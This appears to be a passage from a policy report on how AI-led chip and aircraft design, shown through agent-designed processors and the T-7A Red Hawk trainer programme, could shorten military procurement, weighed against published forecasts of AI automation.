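The agents estimated speed and power with a software model of the whole chip that ran about 200 times as fast as a simulation of the RTL. At first its power estimates were wrong by as much as 250%, but the agents corrected the model against measurements of the circuit design until the error was below 5%. They then tried 58 changes, testing each with the formal checks, the fast model and a circuit implementation, and kept 37.

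| Programs | Performance per watt, relative to the comparison processor |
|---|---|
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02 times |
| 15 held out until the final evaluation | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The headline figure of 4.59 is the geometric mean over all 25 programs, 10 of which the agents had used to tune the design. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that the advantage shrinks to 3.83 times on the 15 programs held out from tuning. This is the better estimate of how Frostbite would do on new work. The advantage was 6.02 times on the 10 programs used for tuning. Part of the gap probably comes from tuning the chip to those programs, though the held-out programs may also have been harder to run in parallel.

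Even the mean of 3.83 depends heavily on which programs the company chose. The held-out results ranged from 1.15 times, for a calculation that repeatedly calls itself, to 23.12 times, for an image-processing operation that splits easily into parallel parts. Removing the highest of the 15 results lowers the mean to 3.37.

Architect Labs compared Frostbite with a core of similar size that it says it cannot name for legal reasons. That core runs instructions in order, two at a time, which makes it simpler than cores that reorder instructions. The company plans to use standard benchmarks to compare Frostbite with larger processors that do reorder them. Until it publishes those results, how Frostbite compares with the processors in laptops and servers is unknown. IlSoftware.it's *Frostbite, nuova CPU promette 4,59 volte più efficienza* adds that all the results so far come from the company's own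 tests. Frostbite's clock rate fell from 800 MHz before layout to 500 MHz after it, which shows how estimates can shrink as a design gets closer to manufacture.

Architect Labs had not announced a fabrication date for Frostbite when it published these results. It is further along with Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones that it presented in August. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote the specification, and AI produced the rest in less than two weeks, including the RTL, tests, proofs and firmware. Redwood runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz. The company projects that a finished chip would have 1.75 times the throughput of an Nvidia module and use 47% less power, but R&D World notes that these figures are calculated from the FPGA measurements.

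| Design | What people supplied | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese processor, 2023 | Examples of inputs and outputs | Finished chip |
| VerCore | 219-word specification | Simulation |
| TurboQuant accelerator | Short brief, research papers, existing software | Simulation, with an FPGA layout |
| BLOOM | Existing processor and design tools | Simulation |
| Redwood | Specification by two architects | FPGA |
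| Frostbite | Target programs and criteria | Simulation, with a chip layout |

The only design in the table that has been made into a chip is also the oldest and slowest, so fabrication doesn't prove that a processor is commercially useful. It would still test the 2026 designs in ways that simulation can't. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to tape out on advanced processes by the end of 2026, so some of this evidence could arrive soon.

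### How chip companies use agents

Established companies have been more cautious, at least in public. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, introduced agents called AgentEngineer in 2025. It described five levels of autonomy, from help with single tasks to agents that run the whole design process and make decisions themselves. Synopsys is well placed to build such agents because they can use its software directly.

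*Bringing agentic AI to silicon development*, from Amazon's chip unit Annapurna Labs, says that language models cannot directly access commercial design tools, that most production code is confidential, and that the knowledge an engineer needs is scattered across unconnected systems. The unit is building agents to address these problems and is applying them to the next generation of Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

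OpenAI used its own models to help design the AI chip it is developing with Broadcom. When the two companies announced the project in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the models had found ways to shrink parts that engineers had already optimised. He said the engineers would have found the same improvements, but perhaps a month later. The models saved useful time, but people were still running the project. Neither OpenAI's account nor Amazon's describes AI doing most of the design of a commercial chip, so these companies have not yet reached the adoption date for hardware, though they are among the likeliest to reach it early.

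### Why hardware is slower to automate

A mistake in software is usually cheap to repair. The AI port of Bun introduced 19 known faults, and the team fixed them all. A fault in a finished chip may require new masks, and Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set for the most advanced process at more than $30 million. If a design has a 30% chance of such a fault, and a repair costs $30 million and takes six months, the expected loss at tape-out is $9 million and nearly two months, excluding lost sales. Lost sales can be by far the largest part of the loss. Sequoia Capital cites reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost over $10 billion in revenue.

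Processors must therefore meet an extremely high standard of correctness. Slashdot reported that the Chinese processor was 99.99999999999% accurate. If that means one error in 10 trillion clock cycles, a chip running at 300 MHz would produce an error about every nine hours.

This is why verification takes up so much of the work. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that it accounts for over half of total spending, and *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* puts programming and verification together at more than 60–80% of design time and resources. In Verkor's spring projects, the agents also used the most computing on verification and timing repair. One unit for adding and subtracting numbers took about nine hours, three quarters as long as the whole VerCore processor, largely because the agents ran 918,000 tests on it.

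Better AI could shorten verification a great deal, since agents can write tests and proofs around the clock and a computer can check most of the results. Reinforcement learning also does best on this kind of work. In that respect, chip design may suit AI better than much ordinary software, which rarely comes with a reference model like Spike. But people still want to understand a design before they spend $30 million on masks. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck for their system, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to settle the main constraints at the start.

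The shortage of public design data should also matter less. Chip companies can give agents access to their private code, and agents can learn from the timing reports and test results that design software produces. Frostbite's agents wrote their specification in a language that one small company invented, so they evidently did not need many public examples.

Better design agents hardly shorten fabrication, in which machines spend months building up a chip layer by layer. Low-volume products can avoid the wait by using FPGAs, as much military electronics does, though this makes them somewhat slower and less power-efficient.

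A hypothetical schedule shows how much this limits the gain. It assumes that design now takes 27 months, the midpoint of the present range of 18 to 36 months. It then assumes 4.5 months, the midpoint of the three to six months that Krishna and colleagues expect for the most complex chips once teams have systems like theirs. The other figures are also assumptions.

| Stage | People lead the design | AI leads the design | AI leads, and the first chip is faulty |
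|---|---|---|---|
| Design up to tape-out | 27 months | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fabrication | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Testing, repairs and preparing production | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 39 months | 16.5 | 24.5 |

If AI makes the design stage six times as fast, the whole project becomes 2.4 times as fast, or 1.6 times as fast if the first chip has a serious fault. After that speedup, preventing such a fault saves more time than any further increase in design speed could.

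### Forecasts for chip design

Krishna and colleagues do not say when teams will reach three to six months. Few forecasts for chip design give dates, and the boldest of those comes from a researcher at Nvidia. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) predicts that within two years, by April 2028, architects who work without AI will be as hopelessly outmatched as people who play chess against a computer.

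Sankaralingam proposes automated "idea factories" that would evaluate thousands of candidate processor designs a week, because there are far more possible designs than companies can explore. A processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about 10^36 variants, while a well-funded company seriously explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation. Sankaralingam says early results suggest that idea factories could cut architectural design cycles from more than ten months to less than ten weeks. In 165 trials, a system of this kind was given problems from published papers with the solutions removed. It produced a workable mechanism in 95% of the trials, finding the published solution in 32% and a valid alternative in 64%.

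These results support the forecast less strongly than they appear to. The published solutions may have been in the models' training data, although that would not explain the alternatives. Most of the 10^36 variants are useless, and good architects do not search at random, so the small fraction they examine is little evidence of how much they miss. Sankaralingam also argues that the scarce skill is formulating the right problem, which the models were given in the trials.

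The prediction would come true if every architect used AI to generate and test ideas, even if people still chose the goals, reviewed the RTL and approved the tape-out. It is therefore a forecast about the first stage of design and does not give a date for AI doing most of the work.

The experiments suggest that agents could reach this capability for digital chips within a few years. Between December 2025 and November 2026, published work went from a core the size of a student project to a substantial redesign of a complex one. Adoption will probably depend on how soon companies trust agents with an expensive tape-out. If a company first trusted them with one in January 2030, the hypothetical schedule would put its chip in production between mid-2031 and early 2032. If agents are capable by about 2030, fabrication time alone could not delay production until the mid-2030s, but four or five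 years of caution before that first tape-out could.

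## A trainer aircraft designed digitally: what faster design did to delivery

Nobody has yet manufactured the agent-designed processors of 2026, so they provide no evidence of how much sooner equipment reaches its users when design gets faster. The US Air Force's T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet for training fighter and bomber pilots, provides some. It was designed not by AI but through digital engineering, in which designers, simulation engineers and factories all work from one shared computer model. But its builders promised much of what people expect from AI, a large cut in design and assembly time, and the programme has run long enough to show what happened to delivery.

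### What digital methods sped up

The T-7A is the first Air Force aircraft designed and built by all-digital methods, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*. Boeing, which makes the jet with the Swedish company Saab, has said the aircraft went from concept to first flight in 36 months. Two prototypes first flew in late 2016, nearly two years before Boeing won the contract.

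Assembly also got faster. Suppliers use the shared model to drill every connecting hole before they deliver a part, so workers no longer drill holes by hand for tens of thousands of fasteners on each aircraft. Boeing told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that this cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80% and raised production quality by 50%. GAO repeats these figures in *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) without checking them. Government inspectors found more than 8,000 differences between the test aircraft and the contract's specifications, although many may have been trivial.

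Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) also describes the jet as digitally tested. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) notes that the programme has a digital model but no plans for a digital twin (a virtual copy updated with data from the real aircraft) or a digital thread (the same live data shared with everyone involved throughout the aircraft's life). GAO thinks both could have made testing less risky. The T-7A is therefore a reasonable trial of digital design and assembly but a poor one of digital testing.

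### Four sets of dates

Initial operation is when the Air Force has enough aircraft, in this case 14, to start training new pilots. It corresponds to the fielding date.

| Milestone | 2010 estimate | 2018 plan | January 2023 plan | Actual or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development starts | November 2012 | September 2018 | – | September 2018 |
| Decision to start production | September 2016 | December 2023 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
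| Decision on full-rate production | September 2017 | September 2025 | January 2027 | October 2028 to September 2029 |
| Initial operation | July 2017 | March 2026 | January 2027 | August to November 2027 |

The T-7A is ten years late by the first estimate and up to 20 months late by the second. Most of the ten-year delay came before Boeing had a contract, while the Air Force gave other programmes priority, so no design method could have prevented that part. The Aviationist (2026) gives 2024 as the original target for initial operation. The 2018 plan may give a later date because it lists the latest acceptable dates rather than the hoped-for ones.

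The Air Force approved production on 23 April 2026 with a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft (Military Times, 2026). The jet's first test flight involving both development and operational test staff took place on 25 June (Ryan, 2026, *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*). It had not entered service by 18 November, though Seck (2026), in *Too easy to fly?*, wrote that it could do so in 2027. Meta-Defense's *The US Air Force’s T-7A Red Hawk Advanced Trainer Begins Initial Production* (2026) puts the deadline for the 14 aircraft at November 2027. NewsInfo.Ru's *Амбициозный проект в Индиане терпит крах*, a Russian account of a Saab investor call, gives August.

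Even these dates depend on starting production before testing ends. The programme expects to finish operational testing of the jet's initial capabilities by April 2028, five months after the deadline for initial operation, and the last development tests by May 2029. The Air Force argues that overlapping production and testing is less risky than flying its 60-year-old T-38 trainers for longer. It limits the risk by approving each of the first three production lots separately. NTSA puts the decision on the second lot in spring 2027 and the third in early 2028.

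Deliveries are also due to continue for years after initial operation. Janes reports plans to buy 23 aircraft in fiscal 2027 and 36 in fiscal 2028, out of 351 altogether. GAO reported in 2023 that the last order was planned for 2034. Training bases will probably still be receiving new T-7As in the mid-2030s, almost 20 years after the prototypes flew.

### What caused the delays

The escape system has been the hardest problem to fix. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy and small rockets fire the seat through the hole. Engineers test this by strapping instrumented dummies into a cockpit and sending it down a track at high speed, which is slow and expensive to do. Early tests showed that the blast could concuss the pilot in more than 20% of ejections, compared with the Air Force's limit of 5%. Pieces of canopy stuck to the dummies, and the parachute could open while the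 seat was out of line, which risks injuring the pilot's spine.

Experts expected fairly small design changes to solve these problems. But 15 months passed between one sled test and the next, partly because Boeing and the Air Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standard, which the Air Force had tightened in 2016, the year the prototypes flew. By late 2025 the system had been through 17 of 22 planned dynamic tests, according to *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E). The system still lacked full approval when production began.

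The flight-control software is better evidence of the limits of simulation. When the jet flew slowly with its nose high relative to the oncoming air, the airflow behaved unexpectedly and the wings moved in unwanted ways. An engineer on the programme told GAO that such behaviour is hard to predict with computer models or wind tunnels. The remedy was to change the software and test it in flight again. In 2023 Air Force experts expected five or six more versions at about six months each, while Boeing planned to finish that summer. The Air Force experts were closer, as Boeing estimated in 2026 that it still needed four more incremental releases and one further release to make the aircraft usable for initial training.

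Test flying was also slow. Weather, maintenance and other operational problems limited Boeing to 42% of its 794 planned test flights between October 2019 and February 2023, or about eight a month instead of 20. Boeing kept one prototype flying by taking parts from the other. The first Air Force test flight in one of the five aircraft built for official testing was on 28 June 2023, according to DOT&E.

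The early prototypes therefore helped less than might be expected from their first flight in 2016. A Boeing manager told Breaking Defense (2023) that flying them made the company confident that later tests would bring no major surprises. But the Pentagon's test office will not use their data in its final evaluation, because the prototypes differ substantially from the later aircraft. In its 2026 assessment, GAO attributed the latest testing delays to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and aircraft sitting idle for lack of spare parts and maintenance staff.

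Suppliers and factories also caused delays. Militär Aktuell lists shortages of avionics and hydraulic parts, too few qualified workers in St. Louis and a strike there in 2025. Saab's chief executive told investors that the factory the company built in Indiana to make the rear fuselage loses about $50 million a year because output is growing slowly. He blamed the high cost of automating the line, trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff, and the difficulty of passing on experience from Sweden. Saab does not expect the factory to reach 50 sets a year, a profitable rate, for several years.

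Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) uses this record to judge digital design, which is only partly fair because the airframe seems to have turned out well. Officials said in 2023 that they did not expect testing to change it much, and in 2026 the programme office still saw a low risk of hardware redesign. The delays came mostly from parts of the job that the shared model did not cover or could not predict.

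### If design had taken no time

The programme's milestones divide the 110 months from contract to initial operation only roughly, because its stages overlap. Boeing began test flights in 2019 and started making production parts in March 2022, four years before the Air Force ordered any.

| Stage | Ends with | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Planned design review, September 2020 | 24 |
| Building test aircraft and clearing them to fly | First Air Force test flight, June 2023 | 33 |
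| Testing before production | Production approval, April 2026 | 34 |
| First production lot and preparing the training base | Initial operation, November 2027 | 19 |
| Training new pilots | Continues for decades | – |

The table omits the three years Boeing spent on its prototypes because shortening them would not have saved time overall. Boeing had the prototypes ready and then waited for the Air Force to choose a winner.

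If the design stage after the contract had instead taken no time and every later stage had come 24 months earlier, the jet would have entered service in November 2025. The programme would have taken 86 months rather than 110, making it 1.28 times as fast. That is only four months ahead of the 2018 plan, because the later delays used up nearly all the time that instant design could have saved.

| Change | Months from contract | Initial operation |
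|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | November 2027 |
| Design takes no time | 86 | November 2025 |
| Testing before production takes half as long | 93 | June 2026 |
| Everything after design takes half as long | 67 | April 2024 |
| Both: no design time, and the rest takes half as long | 43 | April 2022 |

The figure of 24 months could be too high or too low. It uses the planned date of the design review, and some of the building and testing overlapped with design, so removing design might have saved less. But engineers also kept designing long after the review, whenever a sled test or a flight exposed a fault. If AI had cut each software version from six months to two, five versions would have taken 20 months less, but only if the programme could also have flown the tests for each version three times as fast. It was struggling to fly half the tests it had planned.

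If AI could design a complete aircraft in 2030, an air force might still wait years to benefit. One that signed a contract in January 2030, received the design the same day and then took as long as the T-7A programme did over everything else would have its first training squadron in March 2037.

### An earlier attempt at a fivefold cut

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tried to speed up manufacturing as well as design. Its Adaptive Vehicle Make programme, which began around 2010, aimed to develop military vehicles five times as fast. Designers would assemble a vehicle from a library of component models, and software would check whether the combination worked. The design would then go straight to a network of factories that could switch quickly between products. DARPA hoped to find mistakes before building anything, and so avoid the long cycle of building, testing and redesigning.

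In early 2013 more than 1,000 people entered DARPA's first public contest, to design the drivetrain of an amphibious infantry vehicle, and a team of three won the $1 million prize. DARPA had planned further contests for the hull and then the complete vehicle, but held neither. In 2014 it handed the software tools to a new manufacturing institute in Chicago. The programme never produced a complete vehicle, so nobody learned whether the fivefold cut was possible.

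The target was ambitious. A fifth of the T-7A's 110 months is 22 months, so even if design had taken no time, Boeing and the Air Force would have had to do the remaining 86 months of work almost four times as fast to meet it.

### AI in mechanical and aerospace design

AI can produce mechanical designs much as it produces software, because a computer-aided design (CAD) model can be a program that draws, cuts and joins solids. In *CAD-Coder* (2025), Doris, Alam and colleagues trained a model to write such a program from a picture of a part. Every program it wrote for their test ran without errors, and its shapes matched the originals better than those of the larger general-purpose models they tried.

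This tests copying a shape, which is a small part of mechanical engineering. A bracket can match its picture exactly and still crack under load, weigh too much or leave no room for a spanner. Simulation catches most faults in a chip, but it sometimes gives wrong answers for an aircraft, as it did for the T-7A's airflow. An AI system that learned or checked its work only in simulation would repeat those errors.

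LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, used software to design a small rocket engine. The company said the software took less than two weeks to go from the final specification to a design ready for manufacture. A partner printed the engine in copper, and it fired successfully on a test stand in June 2024. The software, Noyron, applies physics and engineering rules that people wrote into it. It is not a language model, so the engine is weaker evidence about AI agents than press coverage of an "AI-designed" rocket engine implied. The engine does show that fast design can lead quickly to working hardware when the product is small, can be printed in one piece, and can be tested in seconds with nobody on board.

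### Where the T-7A is a poor guide

Those conditions hold for many small drones. A drone has no ejection seat, and its developers can crash several in a week without losing much money. A hypothetical drone might take 12 months to design, two to build, four to test, and six to put into production and teach soldiers to use. If design took no time, the drone would arrive in 12 months instead of 24. Its programme would be twice as fast, whereas the T-7A's would have been 28% faster. Design will usually take a larger share of the total when the product is simple and failures cost little.

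Weapons whose performance depends mainly on software could gain still more, because an army can install a new version on equipment it already has. The T-7A will get part of its capability this way. The programme office says the aircraft will reach full capability after initial operation, as testing finishes and new software arrives.

AI could also shorten the stages that delayed the T-7A, which digital engineering mostly did not speed up. Two of the causes GAO gives for the latest testing delays, engineering analysis and software, involve work that a computer can do. An AI system might analyse a flight's data overnight, propose a correction and choose the next flight that would reveal the most. If that had halved the 34 months of testing before production, the jet would have arrived 17 months sooner, nearly as much time as instant design would have saved. AI would have helped less with missing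 spare parts, and not at all with a dispute over who pays for sled tests under a fixed-price contract.

Combat aircraft, however, may take longer to deliver than the T-7A's record suggests. The T-7A is a trainer, without the weapons or stealth of a modern fighter, and it had flying prototypes before its contract began. A fighter needs more testing, much of it in flight.

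## Military decisions set against the range of dates

How much a forecast matters to a military planner depends on how long a decision will bind the armed forces. An air force that starts work on a fighter in 2026 will probably fly it from the late 2030s until the late 2060s, and nearly every published date for automated design falls before it retires. A small drone ordered in the same year may wear out by 2032, so its buyer mainly needs to know whether the earliest forecasts are right.

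### How far ahead armed forces plan

The Pentagon's main spending plan, the Future Years Defense Program, covers five years. The US Navy also sends Congress a 30-year shipbuilding plan. GAO reported in 2025 that major American weapon programmes were expected to take almost 12 years, on average, from their start to a first usable capability.

| Plan or period | Length or target | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
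| Future Years Defense Program | 5 years | Fiscal 2031, counting from fiscal 2027 |
| Average wait for a major American weapon | Almost 12 years | About 2038, for a programme started in 2026 |
| US Navy shipbuilding plan | 30 years | Mid-2050s |
| Service life of a US Navy destroyer | About 35 years | Early 2070s, for a ship that enters service in 2036 |
| China's military modernisation | Basically complete by 2035 | 2035 |
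| British, Italian and Japanese fighter (GCAP) | In service in 2035 | 2035 |

Two of these plans have 2035 as a target date, but neither date is a forecast about AI. Xi Jinping announced China's goal in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain, Italy and Japan set theirs in 2022 for one aircraft, and their engineers will have to settle most of its design well before 2035.

Reform could shorten these periods without AI. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) says that programmes take too long to develop, produce and bring into operation, and describes legal changes meant to speed them up. If those changes work, more equipment will reach users before AI can do most of the design.

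### Four decisions and three forecasts

The next table shows how likely it is that automation will have arrived by each of three points in the life of four purchases, all agreed at the end of 2026. The dates are assumptions. The drone, a slightly altered version of an existing model, lasts four years, the software ten, the aircraft 30 and the warship 35. The aircraft takes 12 years to reach its first squadron, in line with GAO's average.

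Each forecast concerns a different milestone:

- **Early:** Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder, with a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030.
- **Middle:** Astral Codex Ten's forecast for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2045.
- **Late:** the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AGI, with an overall chance of 20% by the end of 2039, 40% by the end of 2050 and 60% by the end of 2065.

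The calculation starts each forecast at zero at the end of 2026 and assumes that the chance rises evenly between the stated dates.

| Decision | Point in its life | Date | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software contract | Design fixed | End of 2027 | 51% | 25% | 2% |
| | First use | End of 2028 | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| | Mid-life | End of 2033 | Over 90% | 46% | 11% |
| Drone purchase | Design fixed | Mid-2027 | 30% | 12% | 1% |
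| | First use | End of 2027 | 51% | 25% | 2% |
| | Mid-life | End of 2029 | 84% | 32% | 5% |
| Combat aircraft | Design fixed | End of 2031 | Over 90% | 39% | 8% |
| | First use | End of 2038 | Over 90% | 59% | 18% |
| | Mid-life | End of 2053 | Over 90% | Over 75% | 44% |
| Warship | Design fixed | End of 2030 | Over 90% | 36% | 6% |
| | First use | End of 2036 | Over 90% | 55% | 15% |
| | Mid-life | Mid-2054 | Over 90% | Over 75% | 45% |

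The three columns refer to different events. An automated coder could write the aircraft's software in 2029 while people still designed its wings, so the early column overstates how soon AI could design the whole aircraft. The late column probably errs in the other direction, because the panel's definition of AGI is so demanding. Kokotajlo's dates also depend on no government slowing development.

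### Which choices depend on the date

The software contract is the most sensitive of the four. Suppose the contract costs $100 million over ten years, and for another $4 million the supplier lets the customer renegotiate or leave after two. If AI can do most of the work by then, leaving saves $20 million. The right to leave is worth buying if

chance of automation in time > cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided

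which here means a chance above 20%. The early forecast gives 68% by the end of 2028 and the middle one 29%, so a customer who believed either would pay. One who believed the late forecast, at 3%, would not. If leaving saved only $10 million, the threshold would be 40% and only the early forecast would justify the payment.

Such a customer should also ask for the program's code and tests, which made the Bun port so quick. A ministry that owns both can later hand the job to a better AI system without having to start again, as it might if it had bought only the right to use the program.

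The drone purchase hardly depends on the forecasts, although the chance of automation by its mid-life ranges from 5% to 84% across them. The buyer will choose a replacement around 2031 anyway and can buy the best design available then. Buying a very large stock is riskier because, under the early forecast, better designs could appear before the army has used it up. A factory that can switch between models keeps more of its value.

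Starting the combat aircraft in 2026 also makes sense across the range of forecast dates. A 12-year programme would deliver it in 2038. Suppose the air force instead waits until 2030 for AI that can design the aircraft instantly, and this saves two years, as it would have for the T-7A. The aircraft then arrives in 2040. Waiting would deliver it earlier than 2038 only if AI also sped up testing and production. If AI halved the remaining ten years, the aircraft would arrive in 2035. But a programme started in 2026 could adopt the same AI in 2030, so even then the air force would gain little by waiting.

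The forecasts matter more for deciding when to choose the aircraft's computers. Under the early forecast, a processor chosen in 2031 might be far behind what AI could design two years later, which is a reason to choose it as late as possible and make it easy to replace. The warship similarly needs spare space, electrical power and cooling for equipment not yet designed. Even the late forecast gives a 45% chance of automation by the ship's mid-life, so a modest allowance is sensible under all three forecasts.

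### Why the early years matter more than the median

A median is a poor guide when the loss from being unprepared is much larger than the cost of preparing. Suppose a ministry can spend $2 billion on protecting its networks, and that this would prevent $40 billion of damage if a rival could automate its cyber attacks by the end of 2029. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. The middle forecast gives a 32% chance of reaching its milestone by then. The late forecast gives about 5%, so the spending would roughly break even for a planner who accepted that forecast, even though its median is in the late 2050s.

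The rival's chance could be lower than these figures, since they describe the first AI system anywhere to reach a milestone, but the difference may be small. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about four months, which is short compared with the time armed forces take to adopt new technology. A rival that gets the technology four months later but takes a year less to adopt it would have it in use eight months earlier.

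Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument. Being unprepared could cause severe harm, and technical staff and the means to test AI systems would be useful even if transformative AI arrived only in 2050. But money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones, and early rules can favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research in ways nobody can measure. They also warn that a planner can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

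The threshold rule offers some protection against that. If securing the networks cost $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the chance would have to exceed 25%, and the late forecast would no longer come close to justifying the expense. However, the rule depends on the estimate of the loss, and officials who want a programme can always assume a larger loss.

Recent budget requests indicate how much over-preparing might cost. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, both in a package separate from the ordinary budget. The AI infrastructure request is nearly as large as the $47.2 billion for munitions in the Senate's bill. If AI chips stay competitive for about six years, those bought in 2027 will be out of date by 2033,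 shortly before the middle forecast's median. The Pentagon would have used them for other work in the meantime, so the money would not all be wasted.

Munitions are already in short supply. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* found that American operations in 2026 had exposed low stocks and limited factory capacity. By December, according to a Defense Daily headline, the separate package seemed to have reached a dead end in Congress, so the administration may not get to make the larger bet.

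### Weeks for software, years for factories

Cyber operations have the shortest lead times. If an AI system can find and exploit faults in computer programs, an attacker may be able to use it within days of getting access, so the fielding date is almost the same as the capability date. Defenders usually need longer because they have to repair every exposed machine, while an attacker needs only one they missed. Sarma and colleagues add that practical obstacles also decide whether a new ability favours the attacker, so a good test score does not prove that the balance has shifted.

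How much of the time a drone works in combat depends on how fast each side can respond to the other's countermeasures. Suppose an enemy needs four weeks to learn to jam a drone's radio, and the drone's owner then needs 12 weeks to send out new software that defeats the jamming. The drones work properly for four weeks in every 16, or 25% of the time. If AI cuts the owner's 12 weeks to two, they work 67% of the time. But if the enemy also gets AI and needs only four days to learn to jam them, they work 22% of the time, slightly less than before either side had AI. An army in that position needs to plan for when its enemy will adopt AI as well as when it will do so itself.

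For other software, testing and release can take longer than coding, as they did for Bun. An aircraft's flight controls also need test flights. The Pentagon is trying to shorten its approvals. According to Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing, contracting and permission to run software as "operational risks". A new team can waive requirements that are not set by law. The House Armed Services Committee has drafted provisions for fiscal 2027 on budgeting for software and deploying AI models rapidly.

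Testing may become a tighter limit as design speeds up. GAO found that, after a May 2025 directive, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which reviewed the T-7A, made large cuts to its civilian staff, including the people who assess individual programmes. GAO thinks the office will struggle to oversee testing properly if the shortage continues. With AI, fewer testers would have to check more designs and software versions. Officials could waive some tests, but crews would then discover some faults in service.

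Production also limits missiles, ships and aircraft, because a better missile design does not supply the rocket motors, explosives or trained workers needed to build it. The administration's package included $113.1 billion to expand and modernise the defence industrial base, far more than it included for AI infrastructure. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues that progress in munitions and shipbuilding needs steady funding, not just one-time payments. Factory capacity is useful whether people or AI design the weapons, so it is one of the safer investments under any of the three forecasts.

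### What Army officers forecast for the 2030s

Two teams at the US Army War College, each made up of five officers working towards a master's degree, have studied the period in dispute and put numbers on their judgements. The Army's training command asked one team, Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues (2023), what "intelligentized" warfare, a Chinese term for warfare built around AI and related technologies, would look like in 2035. In *Techno Warfare 2035*, they thought it 71–85% likely that technologically advanced nations would by then be using partly automated warfare, in which systems make many decisions with little human input.

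They also gave a 46–55% chance that nobody would attain AGI before 2040. That leaves a 45–54% chance that somebody would, which is much higher than the expert panel gives.

The second team, Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024), studied the years 2030 to 2040 for the head of Army Futures Command in *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*. They judged it 71–85% likely that closer integration of people and machines would fundamentally reshape warfare in that decade. They expected the change to be uneven, partly because technology companies would put commercial products ahead of military needs such as intelligence, firepower and supply. They also cited an earlier RAND review that found Army buildings and other facilities fall behind when everything else changes.

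Each team rated its confidence in its findings as moderate. Confidence here describes the quality of the evidence and is separate from the probability. A judgement can be rated 80% likely on moderate evidence, but new information could then easily change that estimate. Frazier and colleagues say this about their own findings.

The main findings of both studies concern how armies will fight and what soldiers will need to know. Neither study estimates when AI will do most of the design of military equipment, and the people who commissioned the studies chose the years, so neither supports a mid-2030s date for automated design. The first study also relied heavily on expected advances in quantum computing and brain–machine links, but coding agents have advanced fastest since then.

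### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has since ordered the Pentagon's leaders to look at the question themselves. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its members include the second-in-command of each service and the officials in charge of weapons buying, research, intelligence and the budget.

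The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI
- analyse the forecast path of AI over several time horizons, including the chips and infrastructure it would need
- assess how rivals might develop and use such systems, and how to counter them
- work out what advanced AI would mean for commanders, including their ability to override it
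- estimate the money, people and infrastructure required, and set measurable goals for budget decisions.

This is close to what a planner facing the three forecasts would need. But the law does not directly require the committee to examine how AI would change the time it takes to design and build weapons, which connects a forecast to a procurement plan. The committee could still examine this, since its members include the officials who could answer the question.

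The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be made public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that it missed the deadline for setting up the committee. Basumallik et al. also point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, may meet only three or four times before it reports, and could delegate the work to junior officials who write a report to satisfy Congress.

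Senator Jim Banks wrote in a letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for both. He wanted the committee to find out how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, whether AI that improves AI could give one side a lasting lead, and how to detect a secret data centre.

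The law ends the committee on 31 December 2027, a month after Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder and seven years before the middle forecast's median. Unless the earliest dates prove right, the department will still need such advice after the committee ends. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment in June that would create a permanent cell to monitor progress towards AGI in China and other rival countries, but the cell would not cover the effects on American procurement.

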